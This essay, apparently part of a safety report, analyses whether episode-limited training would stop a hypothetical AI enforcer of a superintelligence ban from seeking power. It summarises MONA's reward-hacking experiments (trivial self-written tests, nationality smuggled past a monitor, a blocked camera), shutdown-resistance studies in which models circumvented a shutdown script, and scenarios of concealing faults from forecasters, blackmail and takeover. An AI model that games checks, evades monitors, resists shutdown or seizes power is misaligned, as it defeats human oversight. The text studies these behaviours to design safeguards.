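A graded score, which rises with every improvement in the forecast, makes the enforcer look for more improvements even when the regime is already likely to be safe. In the table, expanded surveillance raises the next term's chance of safety from 98% to 99.5%. That adds 1.5 points, more than the 1 point deducted for expanding, so the enforcer expands. With a pass mark of 97%, it has no reason to expand, because maintenance alone is enough to pass. A graded score would also favour a further measure that raised the chance to 99.9%, unless the deduction for it was more than 0.4 points.

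Small differences in safety add up, which is a problem for the simple answer of using pass marks everywhere. If a term is a year, a ban with a 98% chance of surviving each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century, while one with a 99.5% chance has about a 61% chance. A far-sighted planner would care a lot about that difference. Whoever sets the pass mark has to decide whether the higher chance is worth the extra surveillance, which seems like a decision for people to make anyway.

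When assessments are uncertain, a pass mark can also act like a graded score, because safer regimes are more likely to pass. Suppose the assessors' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the pass mark is a 97% chance of safety, a regime with a true chance of 98% would pass about 84% of the time, and one with a true chance of 99.5% would pass more than 99% of the time. The enforcer would again have a reason to expand surveillance, this time to improve its odds of passing. The overseers could reduce this incentive by basing the mark on things inspectors can count, such as working sensors and up-to-date registers, and by letting the enforcer check whether it meets the mark before the term ends.

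Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of a related idea, the "satisficer", an agent that takes the first action above some threshold. It argues that such limits restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, which significantly reduces performance. A pass mark on the closing state is less restrictive, because the enforcer can still work as well as it can during the term.

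### Taking foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a way to train short-sighted agents that still do useful long-term work. It is a defence against reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. It deals only with hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a monitor now to cheat later.

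Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, which might be a move on a grid or a whole document.
2. An overseer rewards the step's immediate result and adds approval for how useful the step seems for the future, without waiting to see what actually follows.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the agent using that step's total alone. Rewards from later steps never flow back to it.
4. The agent takes its next step from the new situation, and the process repeats.

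In effect, MONA replaces the later rewards in the ordinary return with the overseer's approval. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as getting foresight from the reward instead of from optimization. Optimization finds whatever sequence of actions leads to high reward, including sequences that nobody understands. Under MONA, preparing a hack brings no extra reward unless the preparation itself looks good to the overseer.

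The approval is a kind of value estimate, so Bellman's result applies to it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals V*, MONA produces the best long-run policy. They also prove that if it equals the long-run value under an expert's policy, the agent's measured return will be at least as high as the expert's. The agent can therefore improve on the expert even if the expert is far from perfect.

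### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in the main comparisons.

In the programming experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Its code scored well on its own tests and badly on separate tests it hadn't written. The MONA agent's code scored lower on its own tests but higher on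 the separate ones.

In the loan experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent scored almost perfectly without triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality in the summary by describing the same finances more harshly if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent got about 70% right, and the swap made no difference.

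In the third experiment, an agent on a four-by-four grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. The approval came from the value function of a policy that only ever pushed in one box. Blocking the camera didn't help that policy, so the agent got no approval for doing it.

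| Experiment | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | High marks on its own tests, poor code | Lower marks on its own tests, better code |
| Loans | Almost perfect score, using nationality | About 70% correct, ignoring nationality |
| Camera (neural-network version) | Cheats 91.5% of the time, does the intended task 7.7% | Cheats 0%, does the intended task 99.9% |

The camera percentages come from the original team's data, as reported in Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized in the grid. With a long enough horizon, it started blocking the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a range of horizons in which it did so without blocking the camera.

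These results are encouraging, though the settings are small and the researchers designed them to make cheating easy to observe. The programming result may also depend on the model's habits. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) suggested to Lindner that trivial tests are correct too, so MONA gave the agent no obvious reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the model didn't tend to write trivial tests at first and that the grader probably had a slight preference for thorough ones. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a cheat, but an agent might still prepare one for other reasons.

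Follow-up work has been limited, and the core team has moved on to other projects. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera experiment with simple learned classifiers, which are closer to what a real overseer would have. The best run never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration once. The result shows that good approval is hard to replace with simple classifiers, but it doesn't show whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

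Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An enforcer trained with MONA would also miss some strategies of this kind, and its opponents might find them.

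### Whose forecast to use

Approval provides less safety the more it depends on what the agent actually achieves. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The middle column shows how each would apply to an enforcer.

| Source of the approval | Question for an enforcer's step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers imagine finishing the job themselves | Would this help human inspectors keep the ban? | Rules out plans only the AI could complete |
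| Overseers imagine the AI continuing | Can we see why this would help? | Rules out plans they can't follow |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | What odds do traders give the ban? | Traders may foresee success without revealing an ugly cause |
| Overseers finish the job in a simulation | Did the ban survive our exercise? | The AI can steer them into completing a hack |
| The AI finishes the job in a simulation | Did the ban survive under the AI? | Mostly restores ordinary incentives |
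| The real outcome | Did the ban survive? | Is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues observed the problem with simulations in the loan experiment. When they based approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led that copy to use nationality in its decisions.

An enforcer's incentives depend heavily on who the forecast assumes will be in charge next. If the overseers ask how safe the ban would be if this AI kept running it, they will give credit for powers that only the AI could use. If they ask how well human inspectors could take over, they will give little or no credit for those powers, but will still give credit for clear records and working sensors. The enforcer would then have a reason to leave behind a regime that people can run. But human inspectors might be unable to maintain the ban against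 sophisticated opponents, in which case any situation the enforcer left behind would get a low score.

Accurate forecasts can also lead overseers to approve harmful actions. Filan pointed out that MONA is safe if the overseer doesn't notice that a step will lead to a high reward, and also if the overseer notices and sees that the method is bad. It fails when the overseer foresees the high reward but doesn't see that the method is bad. Suppose an enforcer quietly collects compromising material on ministers. Traders in a prediction market might correctly conclude that no government will leave the treaty next year, and the price would rise. The overseers would see a more stable ban and approve the enforcer's actions. Lindner thought this case was less likely than the two safe ones, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

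### Carlsmith's billion dollars

Carlsmith's argument about rewarding good next steps doesn't depend on MONA. In Carlsmith's toy example, you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for further steps as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward you give for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to take control of that reward. If you can recognise good next steps, even though you couldn't have thought of them, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that put you on course to make the money.

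One objection is that if an AI helps you make a billion dollars you couldn't have made alone, a superhuman intelligence must have been aiming at a long-term goal, with all the usual dangers. Carlsmith agrees that the AI is applying its abilities to the long term, but only in the way that your short-term supervision rewards. If that supervision fails because the AI persuades you to accept bad plans, you get plans that look good but don't work, which is better than plans designed to give the AI power.

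Carlsmith also lists reasons for remaining pessimistic:

- The necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Yudkowsky's favoured example is building steerable nanotechnology.
- Developers may not be able to control which goals an AI ends up with, a question about training that this argument sets aside.
- Somebody could easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a long-term one. Yudkowsky describes a planner as "one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing".
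- Training an AI directly on long-term goals may simply work better, so that people who don't will fall behind.

Carlsmith considers all of these fair concerns, but replies to the third that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, and that a technology with dangerous uses doesn't raise all the same problems as one that is dangerous by default. That seems right for an AI that writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky's worry applies more to an enforcer, which already carries out its plans. Replacing its human overseers with an automatic score for the ban's survival might take only a small software change, and officials who find the approvals slow might be tempted to make it.

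Competition matters less if the enforcer starts with overwhelming resources, since it can then be somewhat inefficient and still stay ahead. But its lead has to be large enough to make up for the good ideas that its overseers reject. Carlsmith's assumption that the AI can't seize control of its reward is harder to accept. It is plausible for a business adviser, but an enforcer strong enough to stop any government from building a superintelligence might also be strong enough to coerce the people who score it.

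### Can overseers check an enforcement plan?

Much of an enforcer's work is easy to check. Overseers can read the evidence for inspecting a warehouse, see whether the treaty allows the inspection, and compare the plan with earlier ones. They can't approve every urgent action in time, but they can approve rules for emergencies in advance.

Strategy is harder. Lindner says he finds research proposals much easier to judge than to come up with, and Go offers some support for this. Filan notes that Lee Sedol took AlphaGo's strange move seriously as soon as he saw it, and that people could often understand a surprising computer move after playing out ten more. But Go players can see the whole board, whereas an overseer judging a plan to find hidden laboratories can confirm that it covers every known hiding place without knowing whether there are others. Other AI systems could search for gaps in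 the plan, and any they found would usually be easy to confirm, but finding none would prove little.

The enforcer also supplies much of the evidence that overseers use to judge its plans. If it writes the threat assessments, it is like the programming agent that wrote its own tests. It could describe threats in a way that makes next month's work look easy or its preferred powers look necessary. MONA would remove the incentive to distort an assessment to earn a later reward, but only if the assessment and the plan were separate steps. If the enforcer submitted both together, the distortion would be rewarded within a single step.

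Lindner suggests making each step as long as possible without letting the AI cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For an AI that writes research papers, that might be hours or days. No single length suits an AI that enforces a world order, because an enforcer with the authority to shut down data centres or disable weapons could do irreversible damage in minutes, while an overseer might have to watch a diplomatic campaign for months before it made sense. The enforcer could instead act freely on small matters, follow pre-approved rules in emergencies, and submit written proposals for everything else, and people could carry out the diplomacy themselves.

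Carlsmith's argument therefore works well for inspections and routine upkeep, but less well for anticipating new routes to superintelligence, where the overseers may not know what a good next step looks like. If keeping the ban depends on anticipating those routes, the overseers have to either approve measures they don't understand or accept a higher risk that the ban fails.

### Caring about the future and working for a forecast

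An enforcer that cares about the ban and one that works for a good forecast may do the same things for years, but they act differently when the forecast is wrong. Suppose that on the last day of the month the enforcer discovers a fault in its sensors that the forecasters don't know about. An enforcer that cares about the ban would want them to know, as long as it trusted them to help. An enforcer with a one-month objective would lower the forecast, and therefore its own score, by reporting the fault, because there is no time left to repair the sensors.

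Farquhar and colleagues show that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but they acknowledge that it still has an incentive to control the approval it receives, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The forecasters therefore need their own sources of information, and the enforcer shouldn't choose the forecasters or control what they see.

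Audits can make honesty the higher-scoring choice within the term. If reporting the fault would lower the enforcer's score by 3 points and an audit has a 10% chance of finding a concealed fault before the score is final, the total penalty for concealment has to be more than 30 points. Better still, the overseers could give credit for reporting faults, though too much credit would encourage the enforcer to create them.

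The enforcer that cares about the ban has no such reason to deceive its forecasters when they agree with it. But if they decided the ban was no longer needed, or that human inspectors should take over, it might think they were wrong and try to stop them. The enforcer that works for a forecast would not object to the new policy once the overseers changed what they rewarded.

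## How far a short horizon weakens the incentive to gain power

When overseers add a value estimate to the score, an enforcer can earn points this month for power that it will only use later. If they leave out the estimate and nobody scores the state it leaves behind, an enforcer with a truly myopic objective should have no incentive to gain most kinds of power, though developers may not be able to build such an enforcer. Even this enforcer would benefit from any power it can get and use before the episode ends, and it would have better opportunities for that than almost any other AI.

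### When power pays for itself

Gaining power is usually an investment, like the sensor repair. It costs k points now, and after a delay of d periods it brings in g points per period. In an episode of H periods, the AI collects the gain in H − d of them, so the investment is worthwhile only if

g(H − d) > k.

For example, an enforcer might spend effort worth 10 points (k = 10) on winning over a ministry, which would make its inspections easier by 1 point a month (g = 1) after five months (d = 5). The gain exceeds the effort only if the episode lasts longer than 15 months, so an enforcer with one-month episodes won't try.

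If the task has no end and the enforcer discounts by γ per month, the gains are worth gγᵈ/(1 − γ) today. That is about 5.9 when γ is 0.90, less than the 10 needed to justify gaining power, and about 15.5 when γ is 0.95. Gaining power becomes worthwhile when γ exceeds about 0.93. Developers who relied on discounting would therefore need to know the agent's discount factor quite precisely, whereas an episode boundary at one month leaves plenty of room for error.

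The inequality can also be written as H > d + k/g. Gaining power is worthwhile only if the episode lasts longer than the delay plus the time needed to make up for what the AI gave up to gain it. The numbers in the next table are invented, but the differences between the rows are plausible.

| Way of gaining power | Cost | Gain per month | Delay | Pays in episodes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
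| Build a chip factory | 100 | 5 | 36 months | 56 months |
| Win over a ministry | 10 | 1 | 5 months | 15 months |
| Take over a data centre | 2 | 4 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Copy itself onto idle computers | 0.1 | 2 | 1.5 days | 3 days |

A one-month episode is too short to make the factory or the ministry worthwhile, but long enough for the copying. A more capable AI would also shorten the time each of these takes to become worthwhile. If a new model could win over the ministry ten times as fast and with a tenth of the resources, doing so would be worthwhile in any episode longer than six weeks, so an episode length that was safe for one model may be too long for its successor.

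### Power-seeking theorems and the discount factor

The best-known formal results on power-seeking also depend on how patient the agent is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. The paper proves that in certain environments, "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. "Most" here means that, among the versions of any reward function made by shuffling which states get which rewards, keeping options open is optimal for at least as many as closing them off.

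A small example shows where patience comes in. An agent can go left, to a state where it stays forever, or right, to a junction from which it picks one of two states and stays there. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Going right is then the better choice with probability

1/2 + γ/6.

A myopic agent, with γ at 0, compares only the next state on each side, so it is equally likely to go left or right. As γ approaches 1, the probability that it goes right rises to two-thirds, because the best of the three final states is on the right two times out of three. If the junction led to 99 final states, a very patient agent would go right about 99% of the time, while a myopic agent would still do so only half the time. If going left means being switched off, very patient agents will usually avoid it.

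Turner and colleagues prove one result for every discount factor, but it requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, a symmetry they call hard to satisfy. Another result covers many more environments. For example, it implies that Pac-Man should usually avoid dying, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's normal score. But it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case where γ is 1. The claim that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at everyone else's expense is a conjecture. The proofs concern optimal behaviour in environments with a finite number of states, although Turner later extended the argument to many agents that aren't optimal.

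The most general theorem therefore doesn't apply to a myopic enforcer. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that such an enforcer won't seek power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the theorems reveal much about patient agents either. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland has more options than the outside world, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there. If they would, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because Dreamland's options are all much alike, then counting options is a poor guide to what agents do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and that shuffling those values reveals little about its behaviour.

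This seems a good objection to predicting how an AI with unknown goals will behave, but it gives less reason to think an enforcer wouldn't seek power. People would know roughly what the enforcer was trying to do, and control over potential violators clearly helps to uphold a ban.

### Staying switched on until the end of the episode

Any task that takes time also gives an agent some reason to preserve itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that shutting an agent down early sets back any goal that requires it to keep operating for a while. An enforcer that earned 1 point a day in a 30-day episode would lose 30 points if its operators shut it down at the start, 10 points if they did so after day 20, and nothing if they waited until the end. It would give up at most that many points to stop them. Operators who want to replace the enforcer should do it between episodes, but in an emergency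 they may not be able to wait.

Experiments have found resistance to shutdown in tasks that last only minutes. In a study that Thorstad (2026) discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. The set-up gave them no reason to care about their long-term survival, but a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing the list.

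When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, though only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply, and also by giving a reason for the shutdown. Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence about catastrophes, since the task was harmless and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. That is fair, but the study is still evidence that a short task doesn't by itself make an AI indifferent to interruption.

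*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) illustrates the trade-off between patience and control. An agent whose goal is to discover facts can find 50 facts now, or none now and 101 in the next step. A useful agent should prefer the 101. But suppose the agent can keep running into the next step only by blocking its shutdown button now, which takes all the effort that would have found the 50 facts. The same preference then makes it block the button. With ordinary discounting, it does so whenever its discount factor γ is above about 0.495.

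Thornley calls training impatient agents promising, but notes that every reduction in patience also makes the agent somewhat less useful. An agent that cared only about its next action would probably seem to us to be flailing. An enforcer with a one-month episode avoids this because it is perfectly patient within the month and can do a month's useful work. The same patience means it will make sacrifices on the 2nd of the month to avoid being shut down on the 3rd.

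An agent can accept shutdown for reasons other than a short horizon. Thorstad compares the problem to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked, because its preference depends on whether someone has made the request. An enforcer with preferences like this could accept shutdown on any day of the month, but somebody would have to train it to have them.

### A myopic agent in a sealed room

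*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a design that goes further and leaves an agent with no use for power in the outside world. An ideal reinforcement learner would normally have one. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) explains that such a learner would probably work out that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. It would then take over the world to control that key if it could.

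Their alternative, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence or BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of zero for each remaining step. The argument that this makes it unambitious is short:

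1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the current episode's reward.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then, it has already received all of the episode's rewards.
4. So nothing it could bring about outside would increase them.

Confinement and myopia are both necessary. Without the sealed room, BoMAI could send someone to seize the keyboard during the episode. If its objective covered later episodes, it could persuade the operator to leave the room and prepare a takeover that would benefit it the following week.

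BoMAI also has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might come to see its reward as a number stored in the computer's memory, which the operator could later be tricked into changing. They therefore make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that leaves the outside world frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that simulates it. Given this assumption and a strong enough penalty on memory use, they prove that BoMAI will probably become unambitious eventually, while learning to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor.

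The word "eventually" matters because Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about how BoMAI would behave before then. The algorithm would also have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it, so nobody could run it. And BoMAI still has a use for power inside the room. It might convince the operator that a faulty answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover the mistake later and try again.

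An enforcer can't have the same guarantee. It has to act on the outside world during the episode because the violators are there, and its score depends on what happens there. Control of a port or a power grid could help it this month. It also may not be able to undo a mistake and try again.

A boxed AI adviser could do part of the work from a sealed room. It might write an inspection plan that the operator scored immediately, before anyone outside acted on it. This would resemble MONA's one-step approval, with the sealed room added. But the operator would have to judge the plan without seeing how it turned out, because waiting to count the projects it caught would make the score depend on events outside the room. A forbidden training run on 10,000 chips could also pass the draft treaty's limit in 28 hours, so the adviser could respond in time only if each episode was very short and people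 were ready to carry out its advice immediately.

### Taking power within one episode

A seizure of power that takes three days fits easily into a month. Whether it is worth attempting depends on what the enforcer expects to score without it. If honest work would earn 97 of a possible 100 points, a takeover can add at most 3. If a failed attempt would reduce the score to 0, trying raises the expected score only if the chance of success is above 97%. If honest work would earn only 40 points, a 41% chance is enough.

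A maximum score therefore protects against power-seeking only while the enforcer can do its job well with the powers it has. The incentive to gain more is strongest when violators are winning and the enforcer expects a very low score for the month, which is also when governments are most likely to give it emergency powers. Overseers could weaken this incentive by giving full marks for following the agreed procedures even if a violator succeeds, but the enforcer would then have less reason to improvise when the procedures fail.

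Threats of punishment deter an AI much less near the end of an episode, because a penalty only counts if it arrives before the score is final. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen points out that an AI that only wants reward on its current episode may not worry much about getting caught, since it has no later opportunity to protect and discovery may not matter once it has the reward. This makes it reckless, but it also means that developers will probably see clumsy attempts to gain power while the AI is still too weak to succeed. An AI with long-term goals would have more reason to wait.

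An enforcer that already holds decisive force doesn't need to gain more power before acting. In the inequality, both k and d are close to zero, so using its power is worthwhile in almost any episode. For example, it could prevent every forbidden training run this month by cutting the electricity to every large data centre in the world. A short horizon mainly removes reasons to acquire power for later, and does much less to restrain an enforcer that governments have already armed.

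*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines when the general tendency to seek power helps to predict behaviour. It often doesn't, because an agent may have to choose between options, such as money and influence, that we can't rank by power without knowing its goals. The tendency is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would be useful for nearly any goal. A worldwide enforcer is much closer to that position than a coding assistant.

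The arrangement therefore needs limits that work within the month. Overseers could deduct points whenever the enforcer uses force outside its instructions, or require two governments to approve any large shutdown. They could also give the enforcer control over only some of the world's data centres. None of these limits depends on the enforcer's horizon, and a farsighted enforcer would need them too.

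### How long the AI believes its episode to be

H in the inequality is the length of the episode as the AI understands it, which may differ from what the developers intended. Mallen asks how long an AI will think its episode is when it has the means to do serious damage. A takeover is much more plausible if the AI regards its whole deployment as one episode than if it expects a reward after each small piece of work.

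As Mallen points out, an episode doesn't have to match a single conversation or run of the program. If developers reward an AI separately for checking its own work, the checking is a different episode from the work. If they combine the output of a hundred AI instances and reward the total once, all hundred belong to the same episode. So a bonus for a year without breaches would make twelve monthly inspections a single year-long episode.

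Uncertainty about when an episode will end can be enough to make a long investment worthwhile. The ministry in the earlier example requires an investment of 10 points and returns 1 point a month after five months. If an enforcer is 90% sure its episode lasts one month but sees a 10% chance that it lasts ten years, its expected return is 0.1 × (120 − 5) = 11.5 points. That is more than the 10 points invested, so the enforcer should make the investment even though it thinks it will probably be wasted. The investment stops being worthwhile only when the chance of a ten-year episode is below about 8.7%.

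Overseers would have to make the boundary believable. They could publish the date on which each score becomes final and never revise a score afterwards, even when they discover that the enforcer cheated. This policy would be hard to stick to after a scandal. If they ever reopened an old score, later enforcers that knew about it would have reason to think their own episodes were longer than the overseers claimed.

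Some AIs might also have a horizon shorter than the episode. Redwood Research describes agents that care only about the reward that follows from a single action, and suggests that MONA could encourage this. When all the reward arrives at the end, such an agent behaves much like one that cares about the whole episode. If rewards differed between actions, the agent might be safer, because taking over the world in one action is nearly impossible, though it could still cooperate with itself across actions.

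### Checking and rechecking

A goal with a definite limit can also lead an AI to keep seeking resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly or that its memories are accurate. Since it has nothing else to do, it keeps building better equipment to check, and the goal includes no point at which it should stop.

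Suppose success is worth 100 points, the first count has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each recount corrects 90% of any remaining errors. The first recount adds 0.9 points on average, the second adds 0.09 and the third adds 0.009. The benefit keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the AI recounts forever if there is no penalty for doing so. If each recount deducts 0.05 points, it stops after two.

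A deadline might also weaken an AI's incentive to gain power. An AI told to deliver milk as soon as possible might make the delivery and then use up the planet's resources confirming that the milk arrived. If it were told to deliver the milk within ten minutes instead, it would have nothing to gain after the deadline, because the milk would already have either arrived in time or not.

This reply works for checking after the deadline, which is an advantage of short episodes. But a deadline doesn't limit how much the AI checks beforehand. Ten minutes is too short to convert much of the planet into computers, while a month might be long enough for a superintelligence to take over a large share of the world's existing computers. A deadline should therefore come with a limit on total checking or a penalty for each check.

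A yearly quota is supposed to weaken the incentive in a different way, by giving the AI future production to protect. An AI that has to make ten million paperclips every year could seize the Earth's resources to recount this year's batch, but doing so might provoke people to resist or set off an unforeseen disaster, and either would endanger next year's production. After thousands of recounts, each of these is more likely than a remaining error in the count, so the AI does better not to seize the resources.

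That argument relies on the AI caring about next year. If one more round of checking would reduce the risk of missing this year's quota by one in a million but create a one-in-a-thousand risk of a revolt next year, an AI with a permanent quota would skip it. An AI that cared only about this year would do the extra check, because a revolt next year couldn't affect this year's quota. The quota therefore doesn't restrain a myopic enforcer, and making the enforcer care about future quotas would bring back the long horizon. An AI that wanted to meet its quota for the next thousand years would also have a reason to disarm anyone who might interfere, particularly if it was already strong enough to win.

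The problem is worse for an enforcer than for a paperclip factory, because paperclips are easy to count. Nobody can search everywhere for a hidden superintelligence project, so another camera or informant always makes the enforcer slightly more certain that there isn't one. An enforcer told to make sure by Friday that there are no forbidden projects could justify almost unlimited surveillance before then.

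Overseers could avoid most of this by asking the enforcer to complete a set of inspections rather than to reach certainty. An order to inspect 200 named sites using an approved method is clearly finished once those sites have been inspected. The enforcer might still recheck its own paperwork, but a fixed budget would limit that. People would then have to decide which sites to name and how much uncertainty to accept, and they might leave out the site that most needed inspecting.

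### An enforcer with no reason to protect the regime

The opposite danger is an enforcer that cares too little about the future. At the end of its episode, a truly myopic agent will give up the entire future of the ban for a fraction of a point of reward. It will do this without any hostility to the ban, because nothing that happens after the episode counts toward its objective.

Mallen describes "honest tests" that use this indifference to identify reward-seeking AIs. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training in an isolated container, and the AI knows they may not deploy it if it misbehaves. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to its maximum anyway, if it believes the offer. This result would be valuable to developers, but a violator could make a similar offer. A government that had gained access to the scoring system might promise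 the enforcer a perfect score today in return for passwords that would be useful only tomorrow. A myopic enforcer would accept, even though a farsighted one would see that the deal meant the end of the ban.

Indifference can also leave dangers in place. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might blackmail its operator by threatening damage in the outside world. They note that it would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards, since it doesn't care what happens there. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could respond by doing nothing once the door opens. An enforcer with its own weapons could act without anyone's help. It might set up an automatic retaliation system to frighten a government on the 28th of one month and leave it running when the next month begins.

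The enforcer would protect itself to keep its points, not to preserve the regime. It might resist its legitimate operators in the middle of the month, when it had points to lose, and then let thieves copy it on the last evening. Neyman's night watchman, by contrast, is supposed to resist unauthorised attempts to switch it off at any time and step down when the major powers agree that it should.

Overseers can score protection directly, for example by deducting points if the enforcer's passwords leak or if it isn't in working order at the handover. This gives the enforcer a reason to guard itself, even against legitimate shutdowns unless the rule makes an exception for them. That exception is hard to get right. If the enforcer expects to finish the month with 97 points, giving it 100 for an authorised shutdown would encourage it to provoke one, and giving it 90 would encourage it to prevent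 one. Awarding exactly 97 would make it indifferent, but only until its expected score changed. As Thornley's proof illustrates, any improvement in what the agent could achieve by staying on would break the tie.

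## Whether training in episodes produces an AI with short-term goals

So far, we have assumed that the enforcer wants exactly what its score measures, so a score that covers one month gives it a one-month horizon. Training doesn't guarantee this, because AIs with very different motives can earn the same score.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the span of time over which an action's consequences affect the training update. If an AI acts at noon and nothing that happens after 12:10 affects the update, the incentivized episode is ten minutes long, because training can't directly punish the AI for ignoring later events. The incentivized episode also can't be longer than the training run, so a six-month run puts no direct pressure on the AI to care about what happens in the seventh month.

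Developers also use "episode" for any natural-looking unit of activity that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. This unit often matches the incentivized episode, but not always. For example, a language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Standard training also rewards the model for computation at one token that helps it predict later ones, so the incentivized episode is longer than a single prediction, even though somebody might call each prediction an episode. When developers reward whole responses, the episode ends when the model stops writing, so its length depends on the model's own behaviour, as Yang and colleagues point out. Some developers limit the length by giving zero reward to any response that exceeds the limit.

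Suppose developers train an AI to collect gold coins and score it after ten minutes. An AI that wants as many coins as possible within ten minutes and one that wants as many as possible over all time can behave identically and get the same score. The incentivized episode is ten minutes for both, but the second AI has a beyond-episode goal. Training would penalise the second AI for giving up coins now to get more after the episode, but only if it had the chance to make that trade.

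A reader of Carlsmith's report objected that the definition identifies the events that cause the updates, but not what the updates lead the AI to care about, and suggested calling it the "incentivizing" episode. If developers could read an AI's goals from its internal activity, they could reward it within ten minutes for signs that it cared about next year. Every update would depend only on those ten minutes, yet training would push the AI directly towards a year-long goal. The same could happen by accident whenever having a long-term goal makes good short-term performance more likely.

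The objection seems right, and Carlsmith had already acknowledged that a long-term goal can sometimes earn more reward than a short-term one. The length of the incentivized episode determines which sacrifices training will punish, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the resulting AI's goals can extend.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a later self

Even the incentivized episode can be longer than developers intend. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It can't see what that move was. Its reward depends on both moves:

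| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an agent half a point more this round and one point less next round. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set it to 0, so a truly myopic agent should defect every time.

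The agent did learn to defect when trained with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Cooperating in one round raises the reward for both options in the next by the same amount, so on average this increase doesn't push the agent towards either.

Q-learning, another standard algorithm, failed the test in three of five runs, with the agent cooperating around 80 to 90% of the time even though γ was still 0. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings. When the agent repeats an action for a while, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −1/2, while most of its acts of cooperation follow other acts of cooperation and earn 0. These cases can weigh so heavily in the estimates that cooperating looks about as good as defecting.

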